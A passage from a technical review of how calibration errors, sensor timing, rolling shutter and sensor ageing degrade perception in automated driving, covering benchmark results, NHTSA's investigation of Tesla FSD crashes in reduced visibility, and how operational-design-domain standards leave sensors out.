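Giving the network the correct calibration made its results worse in every row. The network had seen almost the same extrinsic values throughout training, so the new values were also unfamiliar input, and apparently did more harm than the unfamiliar view. A company that moves a network to a new vehicle therefore can't rely on recalibration alone.

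To synthesise the views, a second network estimated the depth in each training image and redrew the scene as a camera in the new position would have recorded it. Training on a mixture of original and redrawn images brought the IoU back to about 0.17 or higher. Nearly all of the loss was therefore due to mismatch, which is plausible since a camera that has moved slightly still records most of the same scene. The score of 0.214 for the highest camera fits the first simulation, in which networks trained for higher cameras scored better.

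Klinghoffer and colleagues report that their method recovers an average of 14.7 points of IoU compared with the network that received the correct extrinsics, but only 4.5 points compared with keeping the old extrinsics. They also trained with three shares of redrawn images and reported the best result for each camera position, which makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice.

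### Changing only the stored values

Most perturbation tests alter the stored extrinsics and leave the images unchanged. In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with BEVFormer, a detector that divides the area around the car into a grid. BEVFormer uses the extrinsics to calculate where each grid position appears in each camera's image and collects features there, so if the extrinsics are wrong, it collects features from the wrong part of the image.

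The team perturbed five of the six cameras in the nuScenes dataset, drawing a new random rotation for every test sample and a shift of up to 10 cm in each direction. The scores below are nuScenes detection scores (NDS) out of 100, which combine average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. CAPE is an existing detector that depends less on exact extrinsics, and NCGR is the team's modified BEVFormer.

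| Largest rotation about each axis | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| 3° | 47.2 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| 6° | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| 15° | 28.0 | 33.2 | 39.7 |

NCGR has a large advantage at 15 degrees, the setting that the paper's summary highlights. At 3 degrees CAPE is still slightly better.

Map-drawing networks can be just as sensitive. In *MapLightning*, the strongest rotation noise lowered the mean average precision (mAP) of an existing network on nuScenes from 26.7 to 12.8, and the strongest shift lowered it to 7.5. The paper's own network stayed at 35.3 throughout because it doesn't use the extrinsics. But the test changed only the stored values, so it can't show how that network would perform if a camera bracket bent in a real car. The image would then move too, and a network without calibration has to have learned its camera's position from the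 training images.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it changes from frame to frame. A bent bracket causes the same error in every frame, so a retrained network could learn to compensate for it, and almost all the lost accuracy would come from the mismatch with the training setup. Vibration causes a different error each time, which a network can correct only as far as it can be inferred from the images. *RECO* (2026) tests both kinds of error, but for roadside cameras, and finds that its detector performs about equally well under persistent yaw errors to the left and to the right.

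### Misaligned cameras and lidars

Detectors that combine cameras with lidar need the two sensors to agree in space and time. Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, tested three such detectors and one that uses only cameras. They rotated each camera's stored direction by up to 5 degrees and also shifted its position. For timing faults, they replaced half of the frames from one type of sensor with the frame before, as if the data had got stuck. These are the mAP scores on nuScenes:

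| Detector | No fault | Misaligned cameras | Half of camera frames stuck | Half of lidar frames stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 24.2 | 17.3 | – |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 25.3 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 33.4 |

The camera-only detector lost almost a third of its score when its cameras were misaligned, while TransFusion, which also uses lidar, lost less than one point. TransFusion's score halved when half of the lidar frames were stuck. Yu and colleagues suspect that TransFusion makes little use of its cameras, since adding them improves its NDS by only 1.5 points. A detector can therefore seem robust to camera misalignment because it gets most of its information from the lidar.

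Sensitivity to misalignment also depends on where the network combines camera and lidar data. *MultiCorrupt* found that detectors that use the stored geometry at an early stage, such as BEVFusion, are particularly sensitive. Its misalignment test rotates 20% of the data by 1 degree at the mildest level, 40% by 2 degrees at the next and 60% by 3 degrees at the highest. An average loss of 2 points at the mildest level could therefore mean a loss of about 10 points in the affected fifth of the data.

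### How large real calibration errors are

None of these tests bases its perturbation sizes on carmakers' mounting tolerances, the obvious standard of comparison. *MambaFusion* (2026) gives 0.5 degrees as a realistic amount of drift in vehicles on the road, caused by heat, vibration and stress on the mounting, but it takes this figure from another publication. If that figure is right, the largest rotation in the test by Yu and colleagues is ten times too big, and the largest in the BEVFormer test is thirty times too big. A rotation of 15 degrees puts an object 50 m away more than 13 m from its true position.

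Measured losses are small when calibration is off by 0.5 degrees. The detector in *MambaFusion* kept 96.7% of its normal score, or 98.1% with an added module that learns to align camera and lidar features. At 2 degrees the module raised NDS by 6.5 points, but it also raised NDS by 1.6 points with perfect calibration, so only about 5 points of the gain came from reducing the effect of misalignment. Individual errors can still be serious when the average loss is small. A pitch error of 0.5 degrees would make a single-camera system misjudge the distance of a car 50 m away by well over 10 m.

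*FGSCalib* (2026) examined 43 manual calibrations of the same camera and lidar. To include 40 of them, it had to allow deviations of up to 18 cm and 1.8 degrees from the reference. An error of 1.8 degrees moved a lidar point by 17 to 30 pixels in the camera image. This shows how well people could repeat one calibration procedure, not how accurately a factory mounts cameras, but it suggests that errors of one or two degrees can occur without damage or ageing.

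### Time offsets between camera and lidar

If a camera and a lidar record an object at slightly different times, the object moves in between by

shift = relative speed × time offset

A time offset of 50 milliseconds shifts an oncoming car by 1.5 m at a closing speed of 30 m/s, and a cyclist crossing the road at 5 m/s by 0.25 m. A parked car doesn't shift once the software has corrected for the vehicle's own motion. A single correction to the extrinsics therefore can't repair a time offset, because the shift varies with each object's motion.

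Published tests provide little evidence about offsets of a few milliseconds. Yu and colleagues tested nine shares of stuck frames, from 10% to 90%, and found that detection scores fell in proportion to the share. That pattern is expected if each stuck frame lowers the score by about the same amount, so it doesn't show how the loss depends on the length of the delay. *MultiCorrupt* also uses stuck frames, in 20%, 40% or 60% of the data.

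Stuck frames can reduce detection accuracy more than spatial misalignment does. On nuScenes-C, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* lists three detectors with an mAP of about 68 under spatial misalignment and about 59 under temporal misalignment (stuck frames). The benchmark doesn't match the two faults in strength, so these scores don't show that timing faults are the greater danger on the road.

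*Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) simulates time offsets by shifting all the lidar points in a frame by the same random distance. A network trained with random noise kept up to nearly 20 points more average precision than one trained without it, although neither had seen misaligned data. But a uniform shift also moves parked cars, so the test resembles a calibration error more than a delay. *Timealign* (2024) addresses delayed lidar data more directly, by using a series of past lidar frames to predict what the lidar would show now and combining the prediction with the current camera image.

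### Rolling shutter

A rolling shutter creates time offsets within a single image. With a readout of 20 milliseconds, an object crossing the road at 15 m/s moves 0.30 m between the first row and the last. Most objects span only some of the rows, so their shapes are distorted less. An object that spans a fifth of the rows leans by 6 cm.

The car's own rotation affects the whole image. If the car turns at 30 degrees per second, the camera's direction changes by 0.6 degrees during the readout, which corresponds to about half a metre at 50 m. For a system that combines camera and lidar data, this acts like a calibration error that appears only in bends.

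Few experiments measure how much rolling shutter harms perception models. One is *Let's Roll* (Hu, Datta and colleagues, 2023), which directly compared rolling-shutter and global-shutter images of simulated street scenes. The researchers rendered 32,400 images per second and built each rolling-shutter image from the rows of 1,080 successive images, which gives a readout of 33 milliseconds. The first image in each series served as the global-shutter image, in which all rows come from the same moment. They trained two detectors separately on each type of image and measured mAP in two ways. The looser measure counts a pedestrian as found if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by at least half, and the stricter one averages results over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

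| Pedestrians and detector | Loose, global shutter | Loose, rolling shutter | Strict, global shutter | Strict, rolling shutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m/s, YOLOv8 | 82 | 82 | 60 | 44 |
| Up to 2 m/s, DETR | 72 | 71 | 40 | 28 |
| Ten times faster, YOLOv8 | 98 | 99 | 72 | 59 |
| Ten times faster, DETR | 96 | 98 | 53 | 48 |

When trained and tested on the same shutter type, the detectors found pedestrians equally well with either shutter but located them less precisely with a rolling one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distortion makes exact positions hard to learn. When the training and test shutters differed, scores fell even on the measure that tolerates imprecise locations. On that measure, with a mixture of slow and fast pedestrians, YOLOv8 scored 63 on rolling-shutter images after training on global-shutter images, and 82 after training on rolling-shutter images.

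The difference in labelling more likely explains much of the loss in precision. Software labelled the global-shutter images, while people labelled the rolling-shutter images by hand. In the slow set, the hand-drawn training boxes were 29% smaller on average. The distortion must have been tiny, because a pedestrian who walks at 2 m/s and fills an eighth of the image height moves less than a centimetre while the sensor reads those rows. Distortion should also do more harm at ten times the speed, but the loss was smaller there. A YOLOv8 model with no training on these scenes scored 12 on the slow global-shutter images and 67 on the nearly identical rolling-shutter ones, a gap the shutter can't explain either.

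The experiment also varied the speed of the pedestrians, not the speed or rotation of a car. A better test would put the camera on a turning car and derive both sets of labels from the simulator. *Minimal Solvers for Monocular Rolling Shutter Compensation under Ackermann Motion* (2017) shows visible distortion in an image from a real car camera and corrects it by assuming the camera moves like a steered car. It demonstrates the correction on the image and the estimated depth, not on a perception model. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reports many more collisions in a driving simulator, but they were caused by a deliberate attack on the rolling shutter, not by motion.

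### Recalibration while driving

A car can recalibrate itself by finding the extrinsic values that best align its sensor data. *BEVCALIB* (2025) trains a network to do this by converting camera and lidar data into overhead maps. Its training included calibration errors of up to 1.5 m and 20 degrees. On KITTI, the remaining errors were a few centimetres and less than 0.1 degrees. A rotation of 0.1 degrees moves a lidar point at 50 m by about 9 cm, far less than the errors in the detection tests.

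Checking such small errors requires an equally accurate reference. *FGSCalib* points out that errors measured on real recordings include the uncertainty of the reference calibration, which was large in its own case. Agreement between two sensors also doesn't prove that either is correctly aligned with the car. If a roof rack carrying both the camera and the lidar tilts by half a degree, the two still agree, so a method that compares only them won't detect the tilt.

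Cars with several cameras allow an additional calibration check, because the cameras are all fixed to the same body. *Joint Multi-Camera LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration via Learned Pairwise Initialization and Geometric Refinement* (2026) first calibrates each camera to the lidar separately, then adjusts all the results together to keep the cameras' relative positions consistent. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) addresses the simpler task of detecting in real time when a camera and a lidar are no longer calibrated to each other, which could signal when to recalibrate.

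Recalibration suits lasting errors, but Yu and colleagues argue that it can't prevent misalignment from vibration, because the camera keeps moving relative to the car. The perception model has to tolerate the remaining error.

### Training for varied positions

Developers can build this tolerance by training on many camera positions or deliberately wrong calibrations. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained one network on half original images and half images redrawn from three other positions. Its average IoU was 0.206 for the positions in its training data and 0.178 for the others, compared with 0.170 for the original network in its original position. One network can therefore work with several mounting positions, including some that were not in its training data.

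The same approach works for end-to-end driving models. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tried to avoid the extra training data by giving a model geometric information from a large pretrained network. This helped more when the camera's pitch or height changed than when the camera moved one metre along the car. VR-Drive, an existing system trained on synthesised views, was the most robust in every test.

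Training on wrong calibrations also explains much of NCGR's success. Its developers added random errors to the extrinsics during training and built in a correction that shifts where the network collects image features. When they switched off the correction in the 15-degree test, NCGR's score fell from 39.7 to 34.3, still well above BEVFormer's 28.0. More than half of its lead therefore remained without the correction and probably came from the training. The network also uses each camera's image to estimate how strongly to correct, but the simulated errors leave the images unchanged, so this estimate doesn't depend on the error. Pan and colleagues accordingly describe it as a setting shaped by the training data.

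Training for faults can reduce a detector's accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained MVX-Net further on all their simulated faults, including missing images and incomplete lidar scans. Its average mAP rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera faults, but fell from 26.4 to 24.6 under lidar faults and from 61.0 to 59.4 on normal data. Training for errors much larger than those on the road may therefore make a car's perception somewhat less accurate in everyday driving, while protecting against faults that rarely occur.

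## Evidence from vehicles in service

In experiments, researchers control when a lens gets wet or a lidar is swapped. Crash reports, workshop records and company announcements can show that the sensing chain also changes in cars on the road, and sometimes how often. These sources seldom show that a change caused a particular error, because the car has no second recording of the same moment from an unchanged sensor.

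Comparing cars with and without a change also requires knowing how far each group drove in the relevant conditions. Suppose nine cars crash in glare, two with new image processing and seven without it. The new processing looks better. But if the cars that have it covered only a fifth of the miles driven in glare, their crash rate relative to the other cars is

(2 / 0.2) / (7 / 0.8) ≈ 1.14

or slightly higher. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance.

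### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

These difficulties appear in an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road only through cameras.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. The new stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, a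 count of all cars equipped with FSD rather than those known to have failed. NHTSA also added six recent incidents that may be related (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), described the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. Since 2026 the agency has defined it more narrowly, as a problem with the *degradation detection system*, the software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA could therefore establish a defect in the warning system without finding out why the perception model missed anything. It has not yet concluded that a defect exists.

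In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert can be as useless as no alert. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 44 metres before braking and another 60 metres while stopping at 7 m/s². If a stationary car blocks the lane and FSD doesn't slow down by itself, an alert less than about 3.6 seconds before impact comes too late for the driver to avoid a crash by braking alone. The alert also became less noticeable after a 2024 update, which NHTSA refers to, changed its colour from red to yellow and removed the chime.

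Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and it identified no possible effect on the other six. NHTSA raised concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

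### Scene and sensor in one crash report

Glare, fog and dust don't divide neatly between the scene, s, and the sensing chain, k, in the formula x = g(s, k). Fog is part of the scene. Dust is part of the scene while airborne, but part of the sensing chain once it settles on the windshield. Glare depends on both, so two Teslas on the same road at the same time can lose different amounts of contrast if one has a dirtier windshield. If a crash report gives only sun glare as the cause, a reader can't tell how much the windshield contributed.

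NHTSA instead defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources that prevent the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote gives examples of what a car can clear or compensate for: wipers deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure adjustment may deal with light shining into the camera. The definition suits an agency that wants to know whether a car coped, but it groups conditions by the available remedy, not by whether the cause lay in the scene or the sensor.

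The removal of radar was a clearer change to the sensors. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. As part of that change, it introduced the degradation detection system through a software update to existing and new cars. NHTSA has since asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the transition. Such tests could show what the radar had contributed, which the crashes alone can't show because nobody knows what a radar would have measured in them.

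### The photon-count update

Tesla also changed how FSD's networks receive camera images. According to NHTSA's summary of an April 2025 earnings call, the company said it had developed a technique called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare.

The change had started years earlier with the network for static objects. Release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2021.44.30.10 (FSD 10.9)* describe moving it from 8-bit images, tone-mapped by an image signal processor, to 10-bit "photon count" streams. The object detection network followed in November 2022, according to the notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 10.69.3 (2022.36.15) with a long list of improvements* (2022). For a time, networks in the same car may therefore have worked from different versions of the same camera image, which a record listing only the camera model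 would not show.

The notes present photon-count streams as an alternative to tone-mapped pictures, which suggests that the streams are close to raw images. Reducing ten bits to eight merges four brightness levels into one on average, and a tone curve that favours dark areas merges more than four in bright areas. Keeping all ten bits could therefore preserve faint edges in those bright areas.

The new format can't restore detail that the image sensor lost to saturation, or light that fog scattered before it reached the lens. The claim that it eliminates degradation is therefore too strong in general, although the format could still help in many situations.

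Tesla retrained all the parameters of the object detection network when it changed the image format. This should have removed much of the mismatch that the new format would otherwise cause. But the training data also changed, with newer automatically labelled recordings and an emphasis on low visibility. If the new network detects more cars in glare, some of the improvement may come from the recordings rather than the format. Separating the two effects would require training a network on the new recordings in the old format. In the raw-image experiments by Liu, Chang and colleagues, removing the ISP made detection worse, so the new format alone might not improve detection.

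### What NHTSA knew about each car

In the summary that closed the first stage, NHTSA stated that it didn't know when "the update" had been deployed or which vehicles had it. That sentence follows the passage on photon counting, but in the summary that opened the second stage it follows the passage on the degradation detection update, so "the update" may mean that one instead.

NHTSA's later questions are stronger evidence that it lacked a complete record of photon counting. In July 2026, its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked which hardware and FSD versions had the capability active, which could use it and which were due to receive it, and whether each crashed car had it at the time. The agency already had some information, because Tesla had given it a presentation on the subject a year earlier. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) says the presentation covered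 camera hardware, software and data captured in low visibility, and asks NHTSA to keep the marked material from the public.

The two letters show how the requested record grew:

| Information | November 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware version of each vehicle | Requested | Requested |
| FSD version and firmware at the time of each crash | Requested | Requested |
| Photon-count capability at the time of each crash | No separate question | Requested |
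| "Vision Failsafe Ranker" at the time of each crash | No separate question | Requested |
| State of the windshield and camera glass at each crash | No separate question | No separate question |
| Camera calibration at each crash | No separate question | No separate question |

The second letter lists the Vision Failsafe Ranker as an update separate from photon counting. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the Ranker's training and test data contained, and how often it raised correct alarms, raised false alarms and failed to raise an alarm when it should have. The agency asked for the same figures for an older version, the Legacy Vision Failsafe.

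One of these questions is whether Tesla adjusted the warning thresholds because of photon counting. A sensor-side shift can also affect a warning system, which is easy to overlook. For example, a system might warn the driver when 20% of the pixels are saturated. If a new image format leaves only 10% saturated in the same glare, the warning no longer appears. This is dangerous unless the perception model now works in that glare.

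The letter also requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would show how visibility affects performance more directly than a crash count does. But they would not separate the effect of information loss from that of mismatch with the training data unless Tesla had also retrained and retested the network for each condition.

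NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. The most informative method would be to replay the crash recordings. If the car saved the image before tone mapping, Tesla could run the old network on the old format and the new network on the new one. If the car saved only finished video, the replay would approximate what the new network would have received. Even a successful replay couldn't show how a cleaner windshield would have changed the image.

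Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete several of them, including the crash-by-crash table, the photon-count tests and the list of software releases in which photon counting was active. In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way, and by early December 2026 there were no reports of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case.

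Meanwhile, Tesla kept changing the system. It began rolling out FSD version 15 in November 2026, with an upgraded vision network trained on millions of internet videos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Findings about the crashed cars may not apply to this version, and a later fall in crashes wouldn't show which change had helped.

Crash rates are also hard to compare across hardware versions. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), Tesla's chief executive said that the older of two computer generations has about an eighth of the newer one's effective memory bandwidth. A difference in crash rates could therefore come from the computer and the networks it can run, even if the cameras produce equally good images.

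### Crashes missing from the data

NHTSA's count of nine crashes is incomplete. Seven came from media reports or from reports under the agency's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Tesla supplied the other two. It told the agency that limits in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

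Tesla has also submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, which led NHTSA to open an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, the automatic reporting system receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that sends data to Tesla. The missing cases may therefore include some of the most serious.

The crash count also depends on the definition used. In 2024, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 2026 letter shortened this to 15 seconds. A crash that happens 20 seconds after the driver takes over from FSD meets the first definition but not the second.

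Crash statistics for a supervised system reflect the driver's performance as well as the car's, and they leave out the unknown number of perception errors that drivers correct. When FSD misses a car in the fog and the driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded. If drivers catch 99 out of 100 such errors, one leads to a crash. If drivers then become less attentive and catch only 98, crashes double even though the car's perception is as good as before.

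NHTSA also receives more information than the public can read. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on two crashes in which its cars had stopped in live lanes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) likewise questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Neither article establishes that the cameras contributed to these deaths.

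Early reports of some crashes lack basic facts. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked police car, although flares and flashing lights marked the scene. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators hadn't independently confirmed this and that the police hadn't released the car's model or software version, so it would be premature to blame the cameras.

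### Calibration after repairs and modifications

Repairs are easier to study than momentary glare because invoices record them and their dates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed owners about crash-avoidance systems in 2023. Of those who had needed repairs to front crash prevention, blind-spot detection or visibility cameras, about half reported a problem with at least one of these systems after the repair.

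The survey is good evidence that owners often notice trouble after a repair, but it doesn't give the share of cars with misaligned sensors. It also counts problems such as a faulty cable or a leftover error message, and it can miss real misalignment. A camera that points half a degree too low may trigger no message, so its owner would report a successful repair. To find the true rate, researchers would have to measure sensor angles in a random sample of used cars, including those whose owners have no complaints. They would then have to test the same cars before and after recalibration to connect those angles with missed pedestrians.

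Many parts of a car can alter a sensor's view. FenderBender's *Explore Vehicle Safety and ADAS Engineering* lists sensor position, mounting points, wheel alignment, ride height, replacement glass and body materials, among others. The article is an announcement for a panel with engineers from three carmakers, and it gives no measurements.

Ride height shows how an ordinary modification can matter without anyone touching the camera. Raising only the rear of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase by 3 cm tips the whole body forward by

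arctan(0.03 / 2.8) ≈ 0.6°

which is slightly more than the 0.5 degrees of drift that *MambaFusion* called realistic. Raising the whole car by 5 cm causes no tilt, but a system that still assumes a camera height of 1.50 metres instead of 1.55 would calculate distances from the road surface about 3% too short. A car that estimates its camera's height and pitch while driving could correct both errors.

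No standard exists for calibrating sensors after a car has been modified, according to FenderBender's *SEMA-Endorsed Legislation to Protect Vehicle Modifications and ADAS Functionality Moves to House*. The article is a news release from SEMA, a trade association for companies that sell such modifications, and SEMA has an interest in clear rules that permit them. The bill it supports, H.R. 7389, would give NHTSA 18 months to study how the ten most common modifications affect driver-assistance systems. The agency could then publish permitted ranges for properties such as ride height and tyre size. NHTSA scheduled a workshop on modifications for 10 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

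Carmakers can also let drivers enter a change in the car's settings. FSD version 15 has a setting that allows drivers to use the system with a bicycle rack attached, which could block part of a rear camera's view. If the car recorded that setting, an investigator could at least separate drives with a rack from those without one. When a workshop fits a slightly different windshield, there is no similar record unless the workshop enters the change in the car's records.

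### Sensors that age

Image sensors develop defects even without mishandling. Glenn Chapman and colleagues at Simon Fraser University tracked *hot pixels*, which register light that isn't there, in ordinary digital cameras over many years. New ones appeared at random times and places on the sensor, and their number grew steadily. This pattern fits damage from cosmic radiation better than a flaw that spreads through the material. Defects accumulated faster in sensors with smaller pixels, and higher gain made more of them visible.

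Chapman's group measured sensors but did not test driving models. The closest evidence of how pixel defects affect those models comes from Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated faults, in which dead pixels did little harm. Hot pixels aren't equivalent to dead ones, because they are bright instead of dark and demosaicing can spread each one into a small coloured spot. An ISP with an up-to-date list of defects can hide a hot pixel by replacing it with the average of its neighbours. Hot pixels are most visible in long exposures at high gain, so a test in daylight could miss whatever harm they do at night.

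Wear on windshields and lens covers probably matters more for glare. Small stones leave pits and wipers leave fine scratches, and both scatter light from a low sun or oncoming headlights. A camera test under an overcast sky could miss this damage, just as it could miss a film of dirt. To measure the effect on perception, researchers could fit old and new windshields to the same car and repeat a drive towards a fixed lamp, with a detector trained on images taken through each. The AAA tests used 2020 models and fresh dirt, so they don't cover years of wear.

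Lidars age in two places, the laser and the cover. If a laser keeps a share e of its original pulse energy and the cover transmits a share τ of its original amount, the greatest distance at which the lidar registers a surface that fills the beam falls to

new range / old range = τ √e

With 80% of the original energy and 90% of the original transmission, the range drops to 0.9 × √0.8, or about 80%, of its original value. These percentages are examples, not measurements from used lidars. A fleet operator could collect real figures by parking each vehicle in front of the same target every month and recording the strength of the returns. Linking those figures to missed objects would take a further step.

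### Waymo's change of sensor generation

A company that runs its own robotaxis can plan a sensor change instead of discovering it afterwards. Waymo described such a change in *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (2024). It went from 29 cameras to 13 and from five lidars to four, and kept six radars. Waymo said the new set was cheaper and no less safe.

The company said that the new generation could draw on experience from earlier ones, as well as new road tests and millions of simulated miles. It expected to begin driving without a human specialist behind the wheel in about half the time. This suggests that much of the earlier work carried over, but time to deployment also depends on staff, computing power, permits and experience with testing.

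Some kinds of data should transfer to new sensors more easily than others. A cyclist's recorded path around a parked van remains useful to a planner whichever sensor observed it, because it describes how the cyclist moved. Camera images and point clouds are specific to the sensors that recorded them, but engineers can convert them by simulation or mix them with new recordings, as TIER IV did with the recordings from its taxi and bus.

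Waymo's account describes the outcome for the whole driving system and includes no comparison using a retrained model. The usual form of that comparison might not be possible, because the fifth-generation perception model might not accept input from 16 fewer cameras without changes to its design. Waymo could instead drive both sensor sets side by side, as Bosch did with its lidars, train a separate model on each, and compare the two. This would show how much less information, if any, the cheaper set captures.

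## What operating-domain taxonomies record and why sensors are left out

NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the hardware, software and image format of each crashed car. An operational design domain (ODD) description could include such information, since it states the conditions under which a system should work. Developers can write these descriptions from an *ODD taxonomy*, a standard list of attributes such as road type and rainfall. The published taxonomies cover roads and weather in great detail, but most have no entry for the sensors.

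### What the documents record

The international taxonomy is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) wrote mainly for systems at levels 3 and 4 of automation. A level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 system has to manage without that help. The standard sorts attributes into three groups:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, type and shape of road, lanes, signs, road edge and surface, junctions, permanent and temporary structures |
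| Environmental conditions | Air temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, subject vehicle |

The entry for the subject vehicle, which is the automated car itself, seems to concern the car's speed rather than its sensors. In a concept paper for a related standard, the industry association ASAM includes only some of the dynamic elements in an ODD, mainly the car's intended speed.

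ISO 34503 covers other aspects of the vehicle in an annex on "operational design conditions". The annex is informative, so a developer can comply with the standard without using it. Its title refers to adding vehicle-internal aspects to the ODD, but a note in the main text describes its contents as factors "apart from the ODD". The standard also sets no requirements for monitoring whether a car is still inside its ODD.

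ISO 34503 grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883. The 2020 edition, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), uses the same three groups and also leaves monitoring requirements out of its scope, although it requires the driving system to monitor both itself and the ODD attributes. It notes that weather can reduce sensor fidelity, but treats this as an effect of the weather rather than a property to record. The current edition, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to using the ISO standard.

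Under a rule in the 2020 edition, a developer who names a broad attribute has to cover everything below it in the taxonomy. Listing "motorways" therefore commits the developer to a system that can handle motorways with and without active traffic management. The taxonomy has no attribute for sensors, so the rule doesn't commit the developer to anything about them.

In the United States, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to the engineering society SAE, published a guide that it calls technology-neutral. AVSC (2020) recommends that developers map the routes, record their roads and weather, and then compare these with what the system can do. This last step takes the perception system into account, but the finished description lists only permitted and forbidden routes, times and conditions.

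Weather labels in an operating-domain description partly stand in for the state of the sensors. AVSC's example is "moderate rain", defined as 0.26 to 0.76 cm per hour. The label represents how much the rain blocks the perception system's view, and the car doesn't have to measure rainfall. This works only if the same rainfall always blocks the view by the same amount. AAA's windshield-spray tests would count as dry by rainfall alone, yet one car repeatedly hit the dummy.

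According to AVSC's definition, drizzle smears on a dirty windshield when the wipers run, whereas rain clears the dirt away. A camera behind dirty glass could therefore produce a worse image in drizzle than in moderate rain, but a developer who permits moderate rain would normally permit drizzle too.

In April 2025, ASAM released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for exchanging ODD descriptions (ASAM, 2025). According to the earlier concept paper, the attributes come from an external taxonomy that users can extend, so a developer could add the lidar model. But under the paper's definition, a description is complete once it places every attribute in the chosen taxonomy inside or outside the ODD, so it can be complete without mentioning the lidar if the taxonomy has no attribute for it.

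The Chinese standard *GB/T 40429-2021* limits the ODD to external conditions such as roads, traffic, weather and light, but it also defines a wider term, *operational design conditions* (ODC), which adds the status of the vehicle, the driver and the occupants. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* argues that the ODC can replace the ODD, because safe operation also depends on the vehicle's internal status.

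*GB/T 45312-2025* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) requires developers to mark each operating-domain element as allowed or not allowed, or to state its permitted range, and the car must be able to identify each element continuously. Developers can also add elements. For example, they could add an entry that allows a 64-beam lidar but not a 32-beam one, which the car could check by reading the part number. An entry for a clean lens would be harder to check, because soiling detectors can miss thin films. The standard's road-surface elements already include mud, along with the amount the system tolerates, but mud on a lens would fit best under vehicle status.

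| Document | What it standardises | Where sensors could appear |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Attributes and rules for descriptions | Optional annex, or an added attribute |
| PAS 1883 (2020) | Attributes | An added attribute |
| AVSC best practice | Terms and a procedure | The assessment before the description |
| OpenODD | A machine-readable format | An added attribute |
| GB/T 45312 | Operational design conditions | Vehicle status, or an added element |

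### The same motorway with a different lidar

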